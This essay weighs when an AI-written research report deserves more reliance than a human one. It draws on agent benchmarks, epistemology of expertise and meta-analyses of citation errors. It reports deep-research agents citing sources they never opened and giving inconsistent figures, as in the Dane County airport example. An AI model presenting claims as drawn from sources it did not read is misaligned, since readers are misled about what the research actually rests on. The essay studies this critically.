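# What Would Justify Trusting an AI-Written Research Report More Than a Human One

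## What a research report is and how an AI system writes one

A research report answers a question by combining claims, sources and inferences for a reader who will not repeat the work. Analysts, scholars, journalists and consultants have long written such reports, and AI systems have been writing them for about two years. A user types a question, and some minutes later the system, usually called a deep-research agent, returns a long document with headings and links. *SurveyWeave* (2026), a paper on automated literature surveys, describes it as an agent that repeatedly plans searches, reads sources and writes a report based on what it finds.

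Checking everything in a report would mean redoing the research, which the reader hoped to avoid. So the reader takes most of the report on trust. Philosophers disagree about what entitles anyone to do that, but the reader still has to decide whether an AI-written report deserves more trust than a human one.

A claim is one checkable statement. A source is the document, dataset or person a claim comes from, and a citation is the pointer from the claim to the source. An inference is a step from some claims to a further one, for example from trials in three towns to a conclusion about towns in general. Often no source contains the inference.

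Many claims in a long report carry no citation of their own. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a standard test for AI-written expert reports, sort claims into six types. One type has a citation in the sentence itself, and two have support elsewhere in the report. The other three only organise the text, cannot be verified, or have no identifiable support. To test an uncited claim, their software looks for the earlier sentences on which it depends and borrows their citations. If C(s) is the set of citations in a sentence s, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the earlier sentences it leans on, the software checks s against

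V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …

This covers far more of a report than checking the visible links would. It still covers only the first three types, so it misses any assertion with no support anywhere.

### Four kinds of human report

"Better than a human report" has no fixed meaning until somebody says which human report. At least four kinds need keeping apart.

A journalist's brief takes hours or days. The writer phones people, reads what is available, and names sources in the text or keeps them anonymous. An editor reads the draft, and a few magazines employ fact-checkers who check each statement. A consultant's report more often takes weeks. A client pays for it and sets the question. The analysts combine public material with interviews and the client's own data. Senior colleagues usually review the result, but much of the evidence stays confidential, so outsiders often can't check it.

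In a peer-reviewed review article, specialists survey the literature of their own field. They choose which studies to discuss, often without stating how they searched. Referees then judge whether the argument and the selection look right, but few open each cited paper.

A systematic review leaves its authors much less freedom. The team writes down in advance which question it will answer and which studies it will include, then names the databases it searches and publishes its search terms. In the strict form, two reviewers go through the records independently and compare their decisions, so each can catch the other's mistakes. The work often takes a year or more.

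An AI-written report might therefore be better than a journalist's brief but worse than a systematic review on the same question. Han and colleagues ran into this variety when they wanted a single measure of quality. They drew on 80 existing standards from 20 fields and ended up with a scheme of 25 separate aspects of quality.

### How a deep-research agent works

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, strip the agent down to three tools. The search tool takes a query and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet of text. The fetch tool takes an address and returns the content of the page. The stop tool ends the research. Starting from a question q, the agent goes back and forth between search and fetch and so builds an evidence pool D = {d₁, …, dₙ}. A language model then generates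 the report r:

r = f_θ(q, D)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by its training. A trained model can use them to produce plausible claims without consulting a source. A sentence in the report can therefore come from the pool or from θ, and the two kinds of sentence look alike in the finished text.

Yu and colleagues say a good report should be grounded in D, consistent across the sources in D, and complete with respect to q. None of these criteria involves checking the report against the world. If a page in D has a wrong figure, a perfectly grounded report repeats the error.

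Working agents add a plan, notes and a citation step to this skeleton, and a claim can go wrong at every stage.

**Plan.** The agent splits the question into smaller ones. In ChatGPT and Gemini, the user can read and change the plan before the search begins, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*. In Claude's research feature, a lead agent saves a plan and hands parts of it to subagents that search in parallel, according to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). In an early version, vague instructions to research the semiconductor shortage led one subagent to investigate the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. If the plan omits a sub-question, the report has a gap that its citations don't reveal. An agent that can revise its plan has some chance of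 filling that gap. *SurveyWeave* points out that older survey-writing systems ran each stage only once, so retrieval errors carried through to the final text.

When an agent searches for sources, it sees only what its queries return, in the order the search engine ranks them. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, which are sites built to rank well in search engines, over more authoritative academic PDFs and personal blogs that ranked lower. Adding guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions helped. An agent can also stop searching before it has gathered everything it needs to answer the question.

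**Open pages.** An agent opens only some of the results it gets. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, an assistant that searches a research group's own papers and reads their full text. Roughly twice as many claims in Munin's answers traced to a passage the model had read itself, compared with a simpler design that gives the model a fixed set of five search results. On the open web, some links are dead and some sites block automated visitors, which leaves the agent with only the search snippet. Yu and colleagues count reliance on snippets as an error, which they call surface-level skimming. Training does not always discourage it. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats opened pages as the main evidence, but its method also rewards an agent for useful snippets from results it never opens.

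**The agent keeps condensed notes** because whole pages are too long to retain. The instructions in *DAGent* (2026), another agent design, call for a running "Fact Sheet" of facts, figures and dates with their sources. Condensing can easily remove qualifications. To guard against this, Munin requires its reading tool to provide a supporting sentence from the document or give no answer.

When the model drafts the report, it may lack evidence for a section that the outline requires. Yu and colleagues describe a report on whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year has a measurable effect on its region. The agent had failed to open many of the sources it cited, including a study of Dane County's airport, yet the report gave figures of 5,512 direct jobs and $425.3 million in wages for that airport. The report also quoted rates of 0.0114 and 0.005 jobs per departing seat, which would give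 5,700 and 2,500 jobs for 500,000 seats, but it put the total at 1,560. Some of the figures from unopened sources may well be right, since they could have come from snippets or from training, but readers can't tell which from the citations.

Some agents cite sources as they write. In the system Anthropic described, a separate CitationAgent receives the finished report and the documents, then looks for passages to cite. A citation added after the sentence is written shows at best that a document supports it, not where the sentence came from. Munin also checks the references once an answer is complete and attaches a warning if it cannot verify one.

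### One claim, from web page to finished sentence

Suppose someone asks an AI agent whether free buses attract more passengers. In this invented example, the town of Eastmere has published an evaluation with this passage: "In the year after fares ended, boardings on the six pilot routes rose by 23%. The operator also added evening services on four of these routes."

The agent searches, and the snippet in the results ends after the first sentence. The agent opens the page and condenses it into the note "Eastmere, free fares, ridership +23% in one year." The note leaves out the six routes and the evening buses. The model drafts a sentence from the note, "Abolishing fares raised bus ridership in Eastmere by 23%", and the citation step finds the passage with the matching number and links to it.

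The finished sentence has an exact figure, an official source and a working link, but it changes the claim in two ways. It turns a rise on six routes into a rise across the town, and it presents free fares as the cause of a rise that came after them. A reader who follows the link and searches for "23%" will find it, and will notice the changes only by reading the whole passage. If the report then concludes that free fares raise ridership by about a quarter, it is generalizing from those six routes.

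If the page had failed to open, the AI system could have written the same sentence from the snippet alone, with the same link under it. Even a faithful summary of the page would have been false if Eastmere's passenger counters had been faulty.

People make these slips too. A journalist with only an hour might write the same sentence. Two systematic reviewers extracting the result separately would be more likely to disagree about the evening buses, and a second reviewer is used to bring out such disagreements.

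### Automated judges

Checking such sentences by hand is slow, so published evaluations rely on language models to grade reports or compare claims with sources. *DRACO* (2026), a set of 100 research tasks from the AI search company Perplexity, lists 13 comparable tests, all of which use a model as judge.

For *DRACO*, experts wrote roughly 39 criteria per task, about half of them on factual accuracy. The judge marks each criterion "met" or "unmet" and gives a short reason. Every criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults such as dangerous medical advice. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the sum of the positive weights, limited to the range 0 to 100%. Han and colleagues instead split the grading between two models. GPT-5.2 scores 101 fixed items from 1 to 10, with notes from subject experts to help it spot errors it would otherwise miss, and the smaller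 GPT-5-mini checks the report's claims against their sources. Grading a report this way costs about $0.50 to $1.

*DRACO* tested other judge models and found that the ranking of the systems stayed the same but the scores changed, so the ranking deserves more confidence than any single percentage. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a report can do well on general quality while individual citations remain unverifiable. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people worked out the error categories on sample records, and GPT-5 then applied them at scale. GPT-5 was also the model inside one of the two deep-research agents being studied, which is not ideal.

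### Current systems and older test results

Most people encounter research modes in ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, the four products that TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) lists. The models behind such products change every few months. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). About a week later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which it compared with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

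Evaluations lag behind the newest systems. *DRACO* appeared in February 2026 and tested OpenAI research models dated June 2025. The error analysis by Yu and colleagues, a paper for a 2026 conference workshop, is based on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two smaller systems. Sometimes a new table includes old results. In September 2026, Zhu and colleagues ran fairly recent models themselves but copied the scores of the commercial research products from earlier papers.

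The age of a test can matter a good deal. In *DRACO*, Claude Opus 4.5 with search and code tools scored 46.7%, and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 59.8%. The same change of model inside Perplexity's own agent raised the score only from 67.2% to 70.5%. Perplexity built the test, and its agent ranked first. The software around the model evidently matters too. Fischer and colleagues gave one model 199 literature questions, and it answered 38.7% correctly without Munin's tools and 87.4% with them.

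Old error figures are therefore more likely to bias a comparison in favor of humans than AI, though nobody can say by how much without running the test again. New models also don't reach every product at once. At the start of November 2026, Google's developer documentation still listed research agents from April. OpenAI runs deep research on its latest models by default but lets users pick an older one, so the date on a ChatGPT report doesn't show which model wrote it.

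## What would make greater trust justified

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read a study of it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, used beliefs like this one to argue that people can reasonably accept what they cannot check. A layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe a claim, even if the layperson cannot follow the evidence at all. The layperson's reasons include the expert's training and, above all, the fact that the expert has carried out the inquiry the claim requires. Hardwig believed in relativity theory without being able to read the books that support it, and thought that people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

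Experts also depend on each other. Hardwig described a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, whose team measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 it wanted. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues reached a given number in the paper. Hardwig also pointed out that most footnotes are appeals to authority, and a research report consists largely of such appeals. Its reader depends on the report's author, who depends on the researchers it cites, who depend on colleagues and earlier studies. This chain has to reach someone who has the evidence.

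Hardwig held that a person's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence only of the expert's competence, not of the expert's claim. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes this and counts a good reason to believe an expert as evidence for the claim. The dispute matters little here, because on both views those reasons are only as good as the assumption that the expert did the work. That assumption can be false for an AI system, as it was for the agent that cited a study of Dane County's airport without opening it.

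### Trust and reliance

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance. To trust someone is to depend on their good will, while mere reliance requires only their dependable habits, fear, or self-interest. Kant's neighbors used his daily routine as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. The two attitudes often mix. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust the shopkeeper to want customers unharmed. Baier's later lectures, *Trust*, describe trust as including a belief in the other person's competence as well as their good will.

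Nobody has shown that a language model bears its readers any good will, so in Baier's sense they can only rely on it, not trust it. Readers of a consultant's report are often only relying on it too, because they have never met the analysts and depend mostly on the firm's habits and its concern for its reputation. Trusting an AI-written report more than a human one therefore means relying on it more, either by checking less of it before acting or by siding with it where the two disagree.

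### Evidence for choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of Goldman's approach, calls it extremely unpromising for the novice to try to settle the disputed question directly, because training gives the experts a large advantage. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence about the experts that the novice could use instead: the arguments they present, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Bell (2026), in the philosophy thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that people now face the same choice among AI "pseudoexperts". Some of Goldman's kinds of evidence apply to AI better than others.

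Track records are the evidence of expertise that carries over best to AI. Goldman thought they might be the novice's best evidence for human experts too, because novices can often check a claim later even if they can't judge it when an expert makes it. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. An astronomer can demonstrate expertise to novices by repeatedly getting such predictions right.

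A track record is in one respect easier to establish for a model than for a human expert. Researchers can give an agent hundreds of questions with known answers and repeat the test under different conditions, which no consultancy would accept. Goldman noted that jurors, by contrast, cannot collect the records of rival expert witnesses. But a model's record goes out of date when the company replaces the model. Goldman allowed an inference from proven experts to the people they train, and one could stretch it to cover a model's successor, though a new version may improve at one task and get worse at another. Many claims in research reports, such as how many jobs an airport supports, also never become easy for laypeople to check.

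Agreement carries over only if the opinions are partly independent. Goldman showed why with some probability theory. Let H be a hypothesis, and let X and Y stand for two experts each believing it. Their agreement multiplies the odds on H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The left-hand bracket is the value of one expert's opinion alone, and the right-hand bracket is what the other expert adds. Suppose an expert believes H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. That expert's belief in H multiplies the odds of H by 4. If an equally good colleague works independently and agrees, the multiplier rises to 16. But if the colleague copies the first expert nine times in ten, whether or not H is true, the right-hand bracket is 0.9/0.9 and the multiplier stays at 4. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector, and adding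 any number of them would leave the odds unchanged.

When two research agents share a model and read the same top search results, their agreement may add almost no evidence. The same may be true when a user runs one agent ten times. A person who goes back to the original data adds more. Human experts aren't fully independent either, because they share teachers and textbooks, and Goldman thought such interdependence was widespread.

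The case for trusting credentials applies partly to AI models. Credentials record the judgment of people who already have the expertise, and a model's test scores serve a similar purpose. It matters who does the grading, because a model's grade of its own reports provides little outside judgment. A test score also only summarizes past performance, so it deserves about as much weight as the track record behind it.

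A reader who can check the premises of an argument can judge it equally well whether a model or a person wrote it. Goldman distinguished this from a less direct use of arguments, in which a novice infers that someone knows a subject because they argue well. That inference was risky even before language models existed because, as Goldman warned, polish can make skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses seem better informed than they are. Models write fluently about almost anything, so their fluency is little evidence of good research.

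Interests and biases also affect AI-written reports, but in a different form. Although a model has no salary to protect, the company that trains it sells products.

### Reliability without inspection

Track records matter so much for AI because nobody can follow the process itself. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) addresses the same difficulty in computer simulations, which run through too many steps for a person to check. Philosophers call such processes epistemically opaque. The paper's answer, computational reliabilism, adapts an older theory of Goldman's. It holds that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the idea to machine learning.

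In Goldman's older theory, believers don't need to know that the process is reliable. But Durán and Formanek say that a researcher who relies on some method of checking a simulation must be able to give reasons for thinking that the method works. The sources of reliability they name are verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself, because it can be idiosyncratic.

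Verification means checking that a program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it. Validation means checking that the results match the world closely enough for the intended use. Comparing a research report's claims with its cited sources loosely resembles verification, and comparing them with the world loosely resembles validation.

In robustness analysis, researchers build several models of the same system that differ in structure, not just in a few settings, and check whether a result appears in all of them. By that standard, rewording a prompt is a weak test of a report's conclusion, and a stronger one is to give the question to a differently built agent that searches different collections. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also describes institutional signs of reliability, such as public and expert debate or stress-testing,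 which keep a system open to challenge and correction.

The theory only partly applies to research agents. A simulation models one system, and researchers can often compare its results with measurements of that system. A research agent takes questions about nearly anything, and a good record on drug trials may be poor evidence that its reports on bus fares are accurate. Someone therefore has to decide which of its earlier reports came from "the same process", a difficulty that critics of reliabilism call the generality problem.

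### The argument in four premises

The ideas so far combine into an argument. A reader is justified in relying on an AI-written report more than on a human one if four things hold:

1. Reports of this kind have fewer serious errors and omissions than the human alternative on such questions.
2. This report belongs to that reference class, the set of similar reports whose record the reader is using to judge it.
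3. The reader has evidence for both of these claims.
4. The errors that remain are no harder to catch than those in the human report.

"The human alternative" is whatever the reader would otherwise use, which may be nothing if they need an answer by the evening. The comparison should count omissions as well as errors, because a cautious author can avoid errors by writing very little, such as three safe sentences about free buses that may be useless to the reader.

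An AI report can have a lower error rate than a human report but contain more errors because it makes more claims. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human report has 8 major errors per 100 claims and an AI report has 5. If the human report makes 40 claims and the AI report makes 200, the human report contains about 3 major errors and the AI report 10. A reader who looks up a single figure should care about the error rate, but one who acts on the whole report should care more about the total and whether any of the errors changes the conclusion.

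**An average can mislead about the report in hand.** Imagine an agent that makes 2 major errors per 100 claims on well-documented questions and 12 on obscure ones. If nine questions in ten are well documented, and the reports are equally long, its average is 3. Human authors who make 5 on both kinds of question look worse overall, but they make fewer than half as many errors as the agent on obscure questions. A narrower reference class would reveal this, but narrowing helps only while the class still contains enough tested reports. The class of reports by this version of this agent on bus fares in small towns would closely fit the Eastmere question, but it probably contains no tested reports.

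Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, lists four circumstances in which users should withhold or reconsider deference to an AI system, even one that outperforms human experts: the question may lie outside the domain in which people validated the system, the system may show signs of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority may disagree, or the user may have reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. An Eastmere resident who knows about the extra evening buses has a reason of the last kind and shouldn't drop it just because the agent is accurate on average. Lange therefore rejects the view that a reliable AI's output should replace the user's own reasons, and treats the output as one reason to weigh with the others.

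The need for evidence is clearest when an agent is right by luck. Suppose an agent fails to open Eastmere's evaluation but reports a figure of 23% anyway, and the figure is right. The reader gains a true belief, but the agent's method didn't make it likely to be true. Durán and Formanek borrow an example from Goldman about espresso. A good cup is more likely to be followed by another if it came from a reliable machine than if a bad machine produced it by luck.

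In an example from Goldman's paper on experts, a man sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone describes the passing traffic. He has some reason to accept the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. He then loses that reason, no matter how many of the descriptions happen to be correct. A reader who discovers that an agent never opened its sources is in the same position.

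A reader may also pick the most accurate agent on the market by luck, having chosen it for its attractive layout. That reader has no justification for preferring its report to the human one, though a strict reliabilist might call the resulting beliefs justified because a reliable process produced them. Relatedly, *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people who depend on computational systems cannot simply assume the results are correct, since an error could easily have serious moral and legal consequences.

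Tyler Burge, whom Goldman discusses, holds that people may accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. Even if that permission extended to machines, it wouldn't justify trusting one source more than another. Goldman observed that when two experts contradict each other, a listener may have a default right to believe either but cannot believe both. To trust one *more*, the listener needs evidence of a difference between them. Even then the listener may be wrong, since, as Hardwig granted, a careful layperson can have good reasons to believe an expert who turns out to be mistaken.

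### Errors that get past the reader

An error that someone catches in time usually does little damage. To compare two reports, then, one needs the harm from the errors that get through. If i stands for a type of error, the surviving harm is

H = Σ rᵢ × sᵢ × (1 − cᵢ)

where rᵢ is how often that type of error occurs, sᵢ is how much damage it does, and cᵢ is the chance that someone catches it before anyone acts on it. The sum runs over all types of error.

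The simplest case has one type of error, equally severe in both reports. All the figures here are invented.

| | Human report | AI report |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors per 100 claims | 8 | 5 |
| Share of errors that readers catch | 50% | 10% |
| Errors that survive | 4 | 4.5 |

The AI report is more accurate but does more harm. The margin is small. If readers caught a fifth of its errors instead of a tenth, 4 would survive and the two reports would tie. A specialist who catches half the errors in either report should prefer the AI report, because it would leave 2.5 errors uncaught and the human report would leave 4. At the original catch rates, the AI report would do less harm if each of its surviving errors did half as much damage as one in the human report, since its total would be 2.25 against 4.

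So the requirement that errors be no harder to catch is stricter than necessary. An AI report with 1 error per 100 claims would do less harm than this human report even if readers caught none of its errors. The four premises are also slightly too lenient, because an AI report could have fewer serious errors in total but more of the worst type. The comparison holds if the AI report has no more errors of any type than the human report, its errors of each type do no more damage, and readers catch each type at least as often.

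Omissions don't fit the formula well. A reader new to the field has almost no chance of noticing a missing study, because there is no sentence to check. Counting missing studies per 100 claims also makes no sense, so anyone who wants one total for errors and omissions has to count both per report.

Lange argues that AI errors are harder to catch than human ones because AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt, and users may come to regard a successful system as infallible. This is plausible for a system that returns only a diagnosis, but less convincing for long reports, since a human consultant's finished report shows no hesitation either. A report with a working link behind most of its claims may well be easier to check than one that depends on confidential interviews.

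However, if thousands of people use the same AI agent, the same mistake can appear in thousands of reports, and a user who asks the agent for a second opinion may get the mistake again. The developer can sometimes correct the error everywhere at once, but only after somebody notices it.

### Whether someone has to answer for the report

Some critics would object to relying on AI reports even if all these figures favored AI. Readers can't blame, sue or shame a model as they can a human author, and on one view that makes the model unfit for trust.

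Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, develops this objection for science. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, and many philosophers hold that this is acceptable only because those colleagues are responsible people whom others can trust. Scientists can rely on instruments because someone is responsible for them, just as people who cross a bridge trust the engineers who built it. But many AI systems reach their results in ways that nobody, including their developers, fully understands. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full responsibility for these systems, and criticizes Durán and Formanek for treating reliability as enough and leaving out responsibility. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models cannot be epistemic authorities if they cannot be held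 accountable. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) also denies that AI systems have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are.

One reply is that reliance is enough. A reader who wants to know whether free buses attract passengers needs true claims and doesn't particularly need a relationship with their author. Kant's neighbors could tell the time by his daily walks, though he had promised them nothing. Accountability does make human authors more careful, but error rates already reflect the mistakes this prevents, so adding a bonus for accountability would count the same advantage twice.

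I don't think this fully answers the objection. A track record covers only the kinds of question that people have tested, but an author who fears for their reputation has a reason to take care with new kinds too. Accountability also matters after an error, because a client who can recover money from a consultant loses less.

The other reply is that a publisher can take responsibility for a machine's report. In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) disagrees with Koskinen about what taking responsibility means. Koskinen requires someone who fully understands the system's inner workings, while Peters thinks it is enough that someone can design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Parents take responsibility for the damage a three-year-old does without fully understanding the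 child's behavior, and a child's brain is more complex than any existing AI. Scientists don't fully understand their own thinking either, so Peters argues that if full understanding were necessary, no researcher could take responsibility for any finding. He also worries that Koskinen's standard would excuse the companies that build these systems.

Peters defends developers' responsibility again in *Living with Uncertainty*, a second reply to Koskinen. *Of opaque oracles* uses the protein-structure program AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to argue that dependence on opaque AI raises no new problem of this kind. For research writing, *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that people who hand part of the work to AI remain just as responsible for mistakes in the final product, and sometimes share that responsibility with the group that designed it.

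The comparison with parents is a good objection to Koskinen's strict standard, since people do answer for things they don't fully understand. But a parent's liability doesn't stop a child from breaking a window. Similarly, a publisher's signature protects readers only if the publisher checks the report beforehand or pays for the damage afterwards, as Deloitte did when it refunded part of its fee for a report written with the help of AI. Someone who generates a report at home has no publisher, and the company behind the agent usually warns that its answers may contain mistakes. That reader has less recourse than a consultant's client, and so needs better evidence about the errors.

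### Motives and conflicts of interest

Hardwig thought laypeople should usually defer to experts, but he made an exception for suspected bias or bad faith. An expert may have a stake in the outcome, refuse to admit a mistake, or cover for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the arguments themselves.

Goldman illustrates one such conflict with a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Friedberg and colleagues found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove bias by itself, because companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well, but it is large enough that a reader should want to know who paid. Consultants have clients to please, and an expert witness who regularly works for defense lawyers has a financial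 interest in giving strong testimony for the defense. Researchers across a whole field can also exaggerate their findings to attract funding, which is much harder for outsiders to detect.

Lange sees AI systems' freedom from social and economic pressures as an advantage. A model has no career to protect, so it won't soften its criticism of someone who sits on a hiring committee. But its developer has commercial interests, which can influence the reports through decisions about training and search. Readers can often find out who paid a consultant, but it is much harder to find out whether a developer's interests have affected a particular paragraph of an AI report.

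The user can introduce bias too. Someone with a research agent can reword the question and rerun it until they get an answer they like, whereas a client who dislikes a consultant's conclusion has to pay for another study. Readers of the chosen report can't know about the discarded ones unless the user kept and shared them.

An agent with no stake in the outcome can also pass on the bias in its sources. Suppose it reads 50 company-sponsored and 50 nonprofit-sponsored drug reports with the same rates of unfavorable conclusions as in the 1999 study. If it counts correctly, it will report that 21.5% were unfavorable. Every citation will be accurate, but if sponsorship distorted the company results, that figure will be too favorable to the drugs. A human reviewer who ignored funding would get the same number. Either author could avoid the problem by reporting the two groups separately, and readers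 can check for that without knowing oncology.

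## How often human-written reports are wrong

We can't say that an AI report has fewer errors than a human one unless somebody has counted the human errors. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for medical journals. Since the 1980s, dozens of teams have checked whether cited sources support the statements attributed to them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 of these studies, which covered about 32,000 quotations. A "quotation" here is any statement that an author attributes to a source, with or without quotation marks. It is an error if the source doesn't support it. Misspelled names and wrong page numbers don't count.

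Overall, 16.9% of the quotations were wrong, and about half of the wrong ones were major errors, which seriously misrepresent the source. In 1985, for example, De Lacey and colleagues found strong claims about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cited sources containing nothing about the syndrome. They also found minor errors, such as a mention of 42 patients where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The 16.9% also includes secondary quotations, in which an author cites a source, such as a review article, for a finding that it took from another study.

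| Type of error | Pooled rate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% | 5–46% |
| Major errors | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% | 2–26% |
| Minor errors | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% | 1–38% |
| Secondary quotations | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% | 1–36% |

The lower rows don't add up to the top one because some studies reported only a total.

The confidence interval is for the average across studies, which 46 studies pin down fairly well. The prediction interval is the range in which one further study's result would probably fall, and it is much wider because the studies differ so much. Baethge and Jergas did the pooling in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the error rate. On that scale the average is −1.59, with a standard error of about 0.1, and the variance between studies is 0.49. The prediction interval is therefore roughly

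−1.59 ± 2 × √(0.49 + 0.1²)

which converts back to 5% and 46%. More studies would shrink the 0.1 but not the 0.49. Part of that variance probably comes from real differences between journals, and part from how strict the raters were. An AI system with an error rate of 10% would beat the average medical article but could still lose to the particular journal a reader has in hand. The journal's prestige is a poor guide, since the correlation between impact factor and error rate was only −0.25.

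Baethge and Jergas found no improvement over the decades, although doctors have known about the problem since the 1980s. Their data don't rule out a slow change. Within the confidence interval for the trend, a rate of 16.9% could fall as low as about 13% or rise as high as about 20% after ten years.

Few of these errors are trivial. In an earlier study by Baethge, 21% of the wrong quotations were highly important to the article's message, 74% were of intermediate importance, and 5% were negligible.

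### Errors per quotation or per reference

An article often cites the same reference more than once. In the studies that counted both references and quotations, each reference had an average of 1.56 quotations, meaning statements attached to it. If a team checks all 156 quotations for 100 references and finds 20 wrong, it can report 20 errors per 100 references or 12.8 per 100 quotations. Many teams reported the first number as if it were a percentage of quotations.

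For 22 studies that gave only the number of references, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations from the average number of quotations per reference. The error rate in those studies was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the other 24. The correction also explains most of the apparent improvement since their 2015 meta-analysis, which put the error rate at 25.4%. When they applied the new method to the 28 studies in that earlier analysis, the rate fell to 17.0%.

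The correction may go too far, because if a team checked only one statement per reference, multiplying by 1.56 adds quotations that nobody checked. Baethge and Jergas acknowledge this and call their estimate conservative. In *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, Mogull (2017) used a similar correction on 15 studies but left out secondary quotations where he could. He found errors in 14.5% of quotations. Nearly two-thirds of these errors were major, or about 9 per 100 quotations, which is close to the 8.0% in the larger analysis.

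Tests of AI reports usually check each cited claim against its source, so their error rates should be compared with the human error rate per quotation. Both rates also have to use the same definition of an error. One sentence in Mogull's review denied any link between serum retinol and cancer, though its source had looked only at breast cancer, and Mogull classed the error as minor. The sentence about Eastmere's buses similarly generalized from six routes to the whole town. A strict judge might simply mark both sentences "unsupported."

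### Why an automated judge found twice as many errors

Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu used a language model to check 2,898 citations to 100 highly cited articles (*Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*). The model marked 34% of the citations as wrong, twice the rate that Baethge and Jergas found in studies that relied mostly on human raters. Given the model's own test results, this difference probably doesn't mean that human checkers overlook half of all errors.

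The software takes the citing sentence, finds the five most relevant sentences in the cited article, and uses Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to judge whether the citation is accurate. It was right on 69% of citations that people had already labeled, and it caught 113 of 220 known errors, or 51%.

Those labels came from *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024). Five life-science students read 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited articles and judged 39.2% of the citations wrong, more than the model found later. The paper used an unusually broad definition of an error, which included "etiquette" errors, where a reader can't tell what a reference is supposed to support, often because it is one of several cited together. These made up 13.6% of all the citations, and without them the error rate falls to 25.6%.

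The model's false alarms matter too. If the test citations had the same share of errors as the whole collection, an accuracy of 69% means that the model wrongly flagged about 20% of the sound ones. The share of citations it flags is then

0.51e + 0.20(1 − e)

where e is the true error rate. If e is 39.2%, as the students found, the model should flag about 32%, close to the 34% it did flag. If e is 16.9%, it should flag about 25%, and two-thirds of those flags would be false alarms.

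So the 34% is about what one would expect from an unreliable checker applying the students' broad definition. The checker's mistakes could account for roughly half of the gap between 16.9% and 34%, and the definition, perhaps along with the choice of heavily cited articles, could account for the rest. I wouldn't treat the 34% as evidence that the older studies missed half the errors.

The human labels are also shaky. The students agreed on whether a citation was accurate with a kappa of only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The seven studies in the meta-analysis that reported agreement averaged 0.73. Newer models may judge citations much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but a fair comparison would still need the same judge and the same definition for AI and human reports.

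### Errors inside systematic reviews

When two people screen studies for a systematic review, their software records each person's decisions, so researchers can count the mistakes. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) examined 25 reviews from one American center. The reviewers made 278,934 decisions about whether to keep or reject a study based on its abstract, and 10.76% disagreed with the final list of included studies. The rate ranged from about 6% to 21% across clinical areas.

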